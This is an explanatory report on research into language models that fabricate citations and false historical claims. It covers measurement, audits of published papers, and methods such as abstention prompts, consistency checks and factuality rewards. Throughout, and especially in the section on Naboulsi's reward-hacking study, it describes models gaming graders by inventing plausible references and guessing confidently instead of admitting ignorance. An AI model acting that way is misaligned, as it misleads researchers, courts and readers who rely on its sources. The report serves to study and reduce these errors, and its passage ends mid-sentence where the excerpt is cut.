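# Methods for reducing hallucinated citations and false historical claims in language models

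## The errors and how they are counted

Large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, can write false statements as fluently as true ones. Researchers call output a hallucination when it reads as fact but is false or has no basis in any source. Two kinds matter most to people who work from sources: citations to books, articles, court cases and archival records that do not exist or do not support the claim, and false statements about the past. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, point to such errors in government reports, court filings and scientific papers.

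Developers and researchers try to reduce these errors by changing the instructions a model receives, training it with rewards for correct answers or sound references, giving it documents to read before it answers, copying citation details from database records, or checking each reference after the model has written it. Published studies differ in what they count as an error and what they divide that count by, so comparing these methods requires knowing both for each experiment.

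### A reference as a prediction

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up.

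A language model generates a reference one token at a time, and its weights contain no list of publications to check it against. The model may reproduce a title word for word if it appeared thousands of times in the training text. It probably won't do so for a title that appeared only twice, but it will still complete the reference. References are also easy to imitate because they have a rigid form (surname, year, title, journal, volume, pages). *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model combines surnames, venues and technical terms that are typical of a field, whether or not any publication matches the combination.

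In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference to an article that does not exist. The reference names Schleider, Abel and Weisz as authors of an article on single-session mental health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on that subject, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The volume and page numbers are plausible for 2022, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do.

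Xu and colleagues' data fit this account. When they repeated the same request, famous papers tended to reappear, while the invented ones mostly changed from run to run. The share of untraceable references also rose with the claimed publication year, from 27.61% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for works dated 2025, which the models' training text could hardly have covered.

### Four kinds of error

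Suppose that a historian named Anna Lindqvist published a book called *Salt and Power in the Baltic* in 1994. Both the historian and the book are inventions for the sake of the example. A model could then go wrong in these ways:

- A fabricated citation refers to a work, court case, archival record or web page that does not exist. The model cites a 2001 article by Lindqvist, "Herring Tolls in Medieval Lübeck", which nobody ever wrote.
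- A distorted citation refers to a real work but gets its details wrong. The model cites *Salt and Power in the Baltic*, dates it to 1998 and adds a co-author named Erik Holm.
- An unsupported citation is correct in every detail but does not back the claim it accompanies. The model cites Lindqvist's book for the statement that Lübeck's merchants paid their sailors in salt, a subject the book never touches.
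- A false historical claim is wrong about the past, with or without a reference. The model states that Napoleon died on Elba, when the emperor in fact died on Saint Helena.

These errors take different amounts of work to find. A search of a few databases will usually expose a fabricated citation, and a comparison with the catalogue record will expose a distorted one. Someone has to read the source to find an unsupported citation. A false historical claim may come with no source, so the checker must first find one. Most large counts therefore cover only fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues count only non-existent titles, although they regard unsupported citations as the more common problem.

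Studies also draw the line between fabricated and distorted citations differently. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, treated a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both title and authors, so they counted a wrong journal name as an error, not a fabrication. Xu and colleagues' software compares only titles and marks a reference as invalid if it finds no record with a title more than 90% similar. Naddaf and Quill report a case that could fall into either category. A dental journal cited a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, under a similar title, with *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint.

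### What a rate is a share of

A hallucination rate can be measured per reference, per atomic claim (a single short statement split out of a longer answer), per answer or per published paper, and the choice changes the figure a great deal. Suppose each answer has ten references, 5% of references are bad, and errors are independent. The chance that all ten references in an answer are good is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of answers contain at least one bad reference.

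Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. If all ten references were wrong in a few answers and none were wrong in the rest, only 5% of answers would contain a bad reference. If no answer had more than one bad reference, the figure would be 50%. Converting a rate per reference into a rate per answer therefore requires some knowledge of how the errors cluster.

An improvement can be reported in percentage points or as a relative reduction. If a method lowers the share of bad references from 20% to 15%, the fall is 5 percentage points, or a relative reduction of a quarter. A fall from 2% to 1% is a single point but a relative reduction of half. Reports of new methods tend to give whichever number is larger, and the reader needs the starting rate to convert one into the other.

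Abstention, where a model says that it does not know or gives no reference, further complicates the choice of denominator. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of responses. But it declined to answer in 52.1% of them, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined in fewer than 3% of responses and fabricated in 13.0%. Opus 4.8 is therefore the better choice for a user who wants as few fake references as possible, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 is less likely to be fabricated.

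### Rates measured in models

Walters and Wilder made one of the early careful counts of fabricated citations. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, each write short literature reviews on 42 topics of the kind first-year university students write about, including the purpose of Stonehenge and the origins of the idea of purgatory. They then searched for all 636 cited works. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, most often in dates or in volume, issue and page numbers. Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and three fifths of GPT-4's were therefore both real and correct. Both models did worse on book chapters, fabricating 70% of those they cited.

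Some later models still had high rates. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, asking each for blocks of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. They recovered 331,809 references from the output and found half of them invalid. DeepSeek's model had the lowest invalid rate, at 14.23%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.84%, while GPT-5 reached 50.92% and Tencent's small Hunyuan model had the highest rate, at 94.93%. The average rate also varied widely by field, from 28.80% in research on computation and language to 80.19% in research on digital libraries. When the team checked 400 of the invalid references by hand, they confirmed 392 as invalid, which suggests that a rule based on titles alone had not wrongly included many distorted citations. The task itself is a larger limitation, because a request for 30 references in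 a narrow field pushes a model past the works it can reproduce. Xu and colleagues present the figures as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use.

Topaz and colleagues used a task closer to ordinary writing. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models without web access to fill the gap. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field the team checked. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated. This made the test harder, because the model had no original to recall and could succeed only by naming another real paper. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and several companies have released stronger ones since.

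Distorted citations can outnumber fabricated ones, but headline figures such as those in *GhostCite* measure only whether the cited work exists. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) covers 641 references that mid-2025 models produced for physics literature reviews. Of these, 3% were fabricated, 64% had wrong details, most often the first author, and 33% were entirely correct. One of the tools tested, ChatGPT Deep Research, fabricated no references and got 78% entirely right.

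Studies disagree about which citation details models most often get wrong. Topaz and colleagues checked the real works that models cited with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the models gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found nearly the reverse in OpenAI's GPT-4o, where 36.2% of the DOIs were wrong but only 14.9% of the author lists. Part of the disagreement arises because Topaz and colleagues checked authors only in references whose identifier worked, which excluded most of the identifier errors.

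*NitiBench+* (2026), a more recent test of memory, uses legal citations from Thai court decisions. In one setting, models receive only the question and the date of the decision and must name the relevant sections of statutes without looking anything up. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the sections a model cites match those the court relied on. Of 13 models with freely downloadable weights, none scored above about 0.3 from memory, and nine scored below 0.1. When given the text of the right sections, the same models scored between 0.47 and 0.88. Citing a real section that the court did not rely on also lowers the score, so a low score does not by itself show that a model invented sections.

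*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a broader measure of factual recall, with difficult questions in business, the humanities and social sciences, science, health, law and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, publishes three figures for each model. One of them, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and refusals as well as wrong answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 10 out of 20, or 50%. A model that answers 30 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 63 has a rate of 7 out of 70, or 10%. But when the second model answers a question, it is wrong 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the first.

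The actual results in December 2026 show the same effect. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, answering 79% of the questions correctly, and had the highest net score, 67 on a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description implies, Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of all questions, and its hallucination rate was more than 50%. The net score is the better guide to progress over time. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The company has since removed questions that became too easy, so the current version is harder.

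AA-Omniscience tests models on facts, not references, so it is more relevant to false claims than to bad citations. Historians have their own tests of what models get wrong about the past.

### Bad references in published work

Authors check some of the references a model gives them, so a model's error rate does not measure how many bad references end up in papers. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure that number directly by collecting 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025 in four repositories: arXiv (preprints, meaning papers posted before peer review, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (preprints in biology), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

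Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then set aside entries that did not look like academic works and cleaned up titles that the software had misread, and a further search brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%. A final search of Google Scholar reduced it further. The remaining unmatched references could still include real works, since some appear in no database and some titles stay garbled, so the researchers did not label any single reference as a hallucination. Instead, they took the unmatched share before late 2022, which had been fairly stable, as the ordinary rate of error and attributed any later excess to language models.

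By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, with the steepest growth starting in mid-2024. Projecting to the end of the year gave an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four repositories. This method would also count the effects of any other change after 2022, such as in the coverage of the databases, as hallucination. However, the excess was larger in arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers.

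The bad references were also spread across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which some references, but no more than a tenth, had no match rose by 3.6 points. This looks more like many authors each accepting a suggestion or two without checking than a handful of wholly fake papers.

Existing safeguards stopped few hallucinated references. In 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But moderators do not audit reference lists and they accept most manuscripts, so an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still appeared on arXiv. The team also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the preprints'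 hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead judged references one at a time. They scanned nearly 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software took every reference with a PubMed identifier, the number that the main biomedical index gives each article, and compared the cited details with the record under that number. When the two disagreed, it filtered out formatting differences and searched four databases for the title. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

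The share of affected papers rose roughly tenfold. The twelvefold rise reported in the press appears to use a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

Both teams date the sharp increase to mid-2024, but they are far apart on its size. For PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. As a share of references checked, their figure is about twenty times as high as the audit's for late 2025. Several things pull the counts apart:

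- The *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A reference to a work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so it entered the audit only if it carried the number of some other paper. Zhao and colleagues searched by title and needed no identifier.
- Topaz and colleagues built their filters to avoid false accusations. Three reviewers who checked 500 entries found 91% precision, meaning that about nine in ten flagged references were real fabrications, but nobody measured how many fabrications the filters missed.
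- A real work under a heavily altered title can add to Zhao and colleagues' excess, while the *Lancet* audit set out to sort such cases into a separate class of reference errors.

The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is an estimate of the total that depends on their baseline being stable. Neither figure proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also name paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as a possible cause of fake references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

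Other counts per paper are higher than the *Lancet* audit's. Naddaf and Quill, working with a company that sells citation-checking software, screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a work they could not locate. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Xu and colleagues confirmed an invalid reference in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences in machine learning and computer security. The share was 1.61% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years, so a good part of the problem at those conferences predates the current tools.

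Some bad references do more harm than others. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini faults the *Lancet* audit for treating references that support a paper's conclusions the same as incidental ones. He considers inaccurate or incomplete AI-generated citations the bigger problem. Fabricated references also tend to stay in print. When the audit ended, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of the audit's authors. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. An author who looks one up may take the Google Scholar entry as proof that the work is real.

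## Why models invent sources, and what prompts can change

A language model that writes references from memory will get some of them wrong, and it rarely says when it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a statistical explanation in two parts. Training on text leads to false statements about rare facts, even if every sentence in the text is true. Most tests of finished models then give more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on commercial models.

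### Rare facts and plausible falsehoods

Developers first train a model on text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. In post-training, they use example answers and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

For the pretraining stage, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can sort this mixture, because it gives every statement a probability: those above a cutoff count as true and the rest as false. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The paper proves that

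share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements mislabelled − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their actual share of the text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability could predict the text better by rescaling those probabilities. A base model that mislabels 10% of a mixture of birthdays will therefore state false birthdays at least about 19% of the time.

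Models make fewer mistakes when there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell it from the other 364 days.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are using a method due to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts 2/E, δ and a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% before subtracting δ.

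References fit this account less well than birthdays do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version that a publication usually appears several times, in CVs, on personal web pages and in other works' references, so few publications should count as facts seen once. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database built from the same text.

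The theorem also applies only to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore says hallucinations are not inevitable.

### When guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of an answer should therefore guess, because it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the expected score for the same guess is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing beats abstaining only above 50% confidence. For a penalty of L points, the threshold is L/(1 + L), or 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

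A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly averages 64 right answers if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. Ranking by accuracy therefore favors guessing, even though it also produces an average of 36 false statements. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores an average of 28, while abstaining still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This kind of scoring can favor guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

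Developers use test scores to choose among models and training methods, and Kalai and colleagues infer from this that these tests cause hallucinations. They did not train models under different scoring rules, so they have not shown this directly. Developers can also reward abstention during training, whatever the public tests measure.

### Fabrication before and after post-training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested a similar idea on references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse on what the measure stands for. If graders favour answers with sources but never check them, an invented reference scores as well as a real one. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before any model answered a question.

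The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic literature and medicine, with 300 questions each. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 are about obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are unanswerable because they are about works that do not exist, so any citation given in reply is fabricated.

Naboulsi put these questions to twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They came from three sets of models with freely downloadable weights. Each set included the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained further on judges' preferences between answers, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

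- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with permission to admit uncertainty instead of guessing;
- the question with a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, without any mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up each citation in five databases, and a language model with web search examined the doubtful ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted as clean.

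For obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Across all questions and prompts, most of the increase came with the training on example answers:

| Models | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, 8 billion | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
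| Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, 70 billion | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates do not mean that they were more careful. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the share of fabricated answers rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained checkpoints. In base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing.

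Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and the difference shrank to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models was almost the same as before, from 35.2% to 74.9%. But one of the added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, also rose, from 47.8% to 71.7%, so not all base models show the fall.

Asking for citations might increase fabricated ones simply because it produces longer answers, with more room for references. The prompt for a long answer tested this. With that prompt, 45.5% of post-trained models' answers contained fabricated citations, 28.4 percentage points fewer than with the request for citations, so length explains only part of the rise.

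The number of citations explains more of the difference. Answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.87 when it did not, and each additional citation is another chance for the answer to count as fabricated. When Naboulsi adjusted for citation count in the larger set of checkpoints, the odds ratio between base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 means no difference.

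### Reward hacking or obedience

Post-training increased fabrication about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted the largest increase for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably cannot recall it. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Using fifteen raised the chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

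Another experiment shows how a grader that doesn't check sources could encourage fabrication. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the final OLMo 2 release above the base model in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The program was rewarding the number of citations, and real graders may do the same.

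Instruction-following could explain the main results as well as reward hacking does. Post-trained models are better at doing what a prompt asks. A model that complies with a request for two citations, but cannot check them, will invent some even if no grader rewarded it for citing. The result from the prompt for a long answer does not rule this out. Only an experiment that changed the rewards during training could distinguish between these explanations, so Naboulsi calls reward hacking possible but unproven.

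The differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. The original plan was to accept every citation that the databases matched, but when Naboulsi checked 20 such citations by hand, 8 were fabricated. The figures above come from a recheck of 6,852 citations. Without it, the difference of 47.8 points would be 33.5, and the contrast with long answers would be 12.6 points instead of 28.4. The language model used as a judge was also wrong about one in five of the citations it called fabricated. The study included no commercial models.

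### Stricter demands on references

Prompts often specify more than the number of references. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave 144 questions from six areas, including the humanities, to four models that could not look anything up, and compared five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for a paragraph with five references. One variant limited the references to a range of publication years, and another asked for a literature survey with eight references. A third told the model not to claim access to its training documents, an instruction used in some companies' writing assistants. The last combined all three constraints.

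Software compared the 17,443 resulting references with two databases and scored each match, giving the title 60% of the weight, the authors 20%, the year 15% and the venue 5%. References that scored at least 0.85 out of 1 counted as existing:

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Limited years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
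| Literature survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims about training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Of the rest, the software labelled those scoring below 0.60 as fabricated and left the others unresolved. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. They could not determine whether the other 15 were real.

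Limiting references to a range of publication years did more harm than any other single constraint. At most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the range, but far fewer of the works existed. For Claude Sonnet, the share of clear fabrications rose from 15.7% to 34.7%. However, every range ended in 2025 and the typical one covered five years, so the models had to cite recent work that their training text barely included. Xu and colleagues found that invalid references increase with the claimed publication year, which suggests that a range of older years would have done less harm.

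The effect of asking for more references varied by model. Claude Sonnet did better on the survey than on the baseline, presumably because it could recall enough real works to fill the longer list. The two small models did worse.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot produce 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims about concepts. Dropping the request for references may therefore replace errors that a database search can catch with errors that are harder to find.

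Users who want references generally have to ask for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten commercial models, and none gave formal citations when the prompt did not mention citations. Many answers to Naboulsi's questions did contain unrequested citations, probably because the questions were about particular works and cases.

### Permission to abstain

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may say it does not know. Naboulsi tested a prompt that told models uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across base and post-trained models combined, the share of fabricated answers fell from 29.4% to 8.2% for obscure works and from 55.0% to 13.9% for unanswerable questions, but only from 16.2% to 11.4% for well-known works.

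Much of the improvement came from citing less. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Among answers that did cite something, the fabricated share fell only from about half to about a third, so a user who receives a reference under this prompt still has to check it. The instruction also helped some checkpoints far more than others.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern in legal citations. The researchers asked 21 models to name the cases cited in real US court opinions without looking anything up. No model scored above 7 out of 100. Of the 21 models, 20 named a specific case instead of abstaining in more than 94% of their poor answers. Explicitly telling models to admit uncertainty made them abstain more often and prevented some of these confident fabrications. It did not make their citations more accurate, since permission to abstain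 does not help a model remember a case.

A prompt can also state the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. They told the models that abstaining would earn half the credit of a right answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point for an error. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average net score rose from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. Although the models adjusted to the stated terms, all four scored below zero under terms equivalent to penalties of 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering.

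### Asking the model again

A user can also question the model about a reference it has given. In 2023, Ayush Agrawal, Mirac Suzgun, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai described a way to do this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* The user asks several times, in separate conversations, who wrote the work, and compares the answers. A model that has learned a real reference should keep naming the same authors, while one that invented the title will probably invent new authors each time. For the imaginary article "Herring Tolls in Medieval Lübeck", the model might name Lindqvist in one conversation and Holm in the next.

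The method needs no database, but it accepts some fake references and rejects some real ones. A model may consistently attribute an invented title to the most likely specialist, as in the fake reference to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. It may also give inconsistent co-authors for a real paper. In Topaz and colleagues' tests, models gave the full author list correctly for only about half of the real works they cited, so a strict comparison would reject many genuine references.

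Kalai and colleagues tested a related check on newer models. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The published scores imply the following shares of right and wrong answers when the prompt said nothing about scoring:

| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
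|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Right answers also fell, by 3 to 13 points, and each question took three runs instead of one. Because the check lowers accuracy, a developer judged on accuracy has a reason not to use it. Combined with a stated penalty of 1 point, the check gave every model its best net score, from 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

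SimpleQA tests short factual answers, whereas a reference has several parts, each of which can be wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports fewer hallucinated references among works that a model named repeatedly when given the same prompt, and among works that several models named. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that famous papers tend to reappear from run to run while invented ones change. Filtering references by repetition or by agreement between models favours well-known works, so it could easily exclude a correct reference to an obscure monograph.

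Asking a model directly whether a citation is right is harder to evaluate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.8 out of 100 when it had to name the cases cited in an opinion, but 70.4 when it had to judge whether a given case was the right one and correct it if not. On the same two tasks, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.06 and 90.8. The smaller model is very unlikely to know more case law than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a high score on the judging task is weak evidence that a model can recognize its own fabrications.

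A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, seem to contain some information about whether a citation is real. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. On questions it had not seen, the classifier separated fabricated from real citations with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Users of commercial models cannot read activations because they do not have access to the weights, and Naboulsi did not test whether a prompt can draw out the same information.

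## Training with rewards for factual answers

Unlike a prompt, which affects only one conversation, training changes a model's weights. Kalai et al. and Naboulsi suspected that scoring methods encourage models to invent things, but neither study varied the rewards during training. Other teams have varied them, rewarding models based on whether their answers are true.

### Why ratings miss invented facts

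In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on the preferences of human raters, who compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score any answer, and the language model then trains to earn higher scores. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

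Raters can quickly see whether an answer is clear, polite and detailed, but they have to look up each claim to find invented facts, and a short biography can contain 30 separate claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $4 per answer for this checking. A rater who skips the checking may prefer a detailed answer with invented facts to a vaguer one that is correct, and the reward model will learn that preference.

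Replacing the human rater with a language model does not solve the problem. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B using another model's 0-to-10 ratings of overall quality as the reward. The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised its rating by only 0.1.

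*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also included RLHF in its comparisons. When models answered from memory, RLHF raised the average share of wrong answers from 61.4% to 62.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 53.1% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had documents to read, RLHF lowered the share by 0.9 percentage points for Qwen and 4.5 for Llama.

In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues used automatic checks of factual accuracy to decide which answers a model should prefer. One such check, FActScore, splits an answer into individual claims and looks for evidence for each in Wikipedia. The team then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. FLAME (2024) applied the idea to a broader range of instructions.

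These methods rely on pairs that researchers collect before training. As the model changes, it makes new errors that the pairs do not cover. Chen, Asai and colleagues say this is why DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's share of false claims only to 53.4%. Their method checks answers that the model writes during training.

### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues call this method Binary RAR, for binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

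1. The team takes prompts from a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models and keeps those whose replies contain checkable facts. For each prompt, they search Google using the existing reply and store up to ten web pages. They discard prompts with fewer than three pages.
2. During training, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
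4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.
5. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Storing the pages in advance avoids web searches during training. The verifier also checks each answer as a whole, which makes training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore, a method that checks claims one by one.

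The training objective is to maximize the average value of

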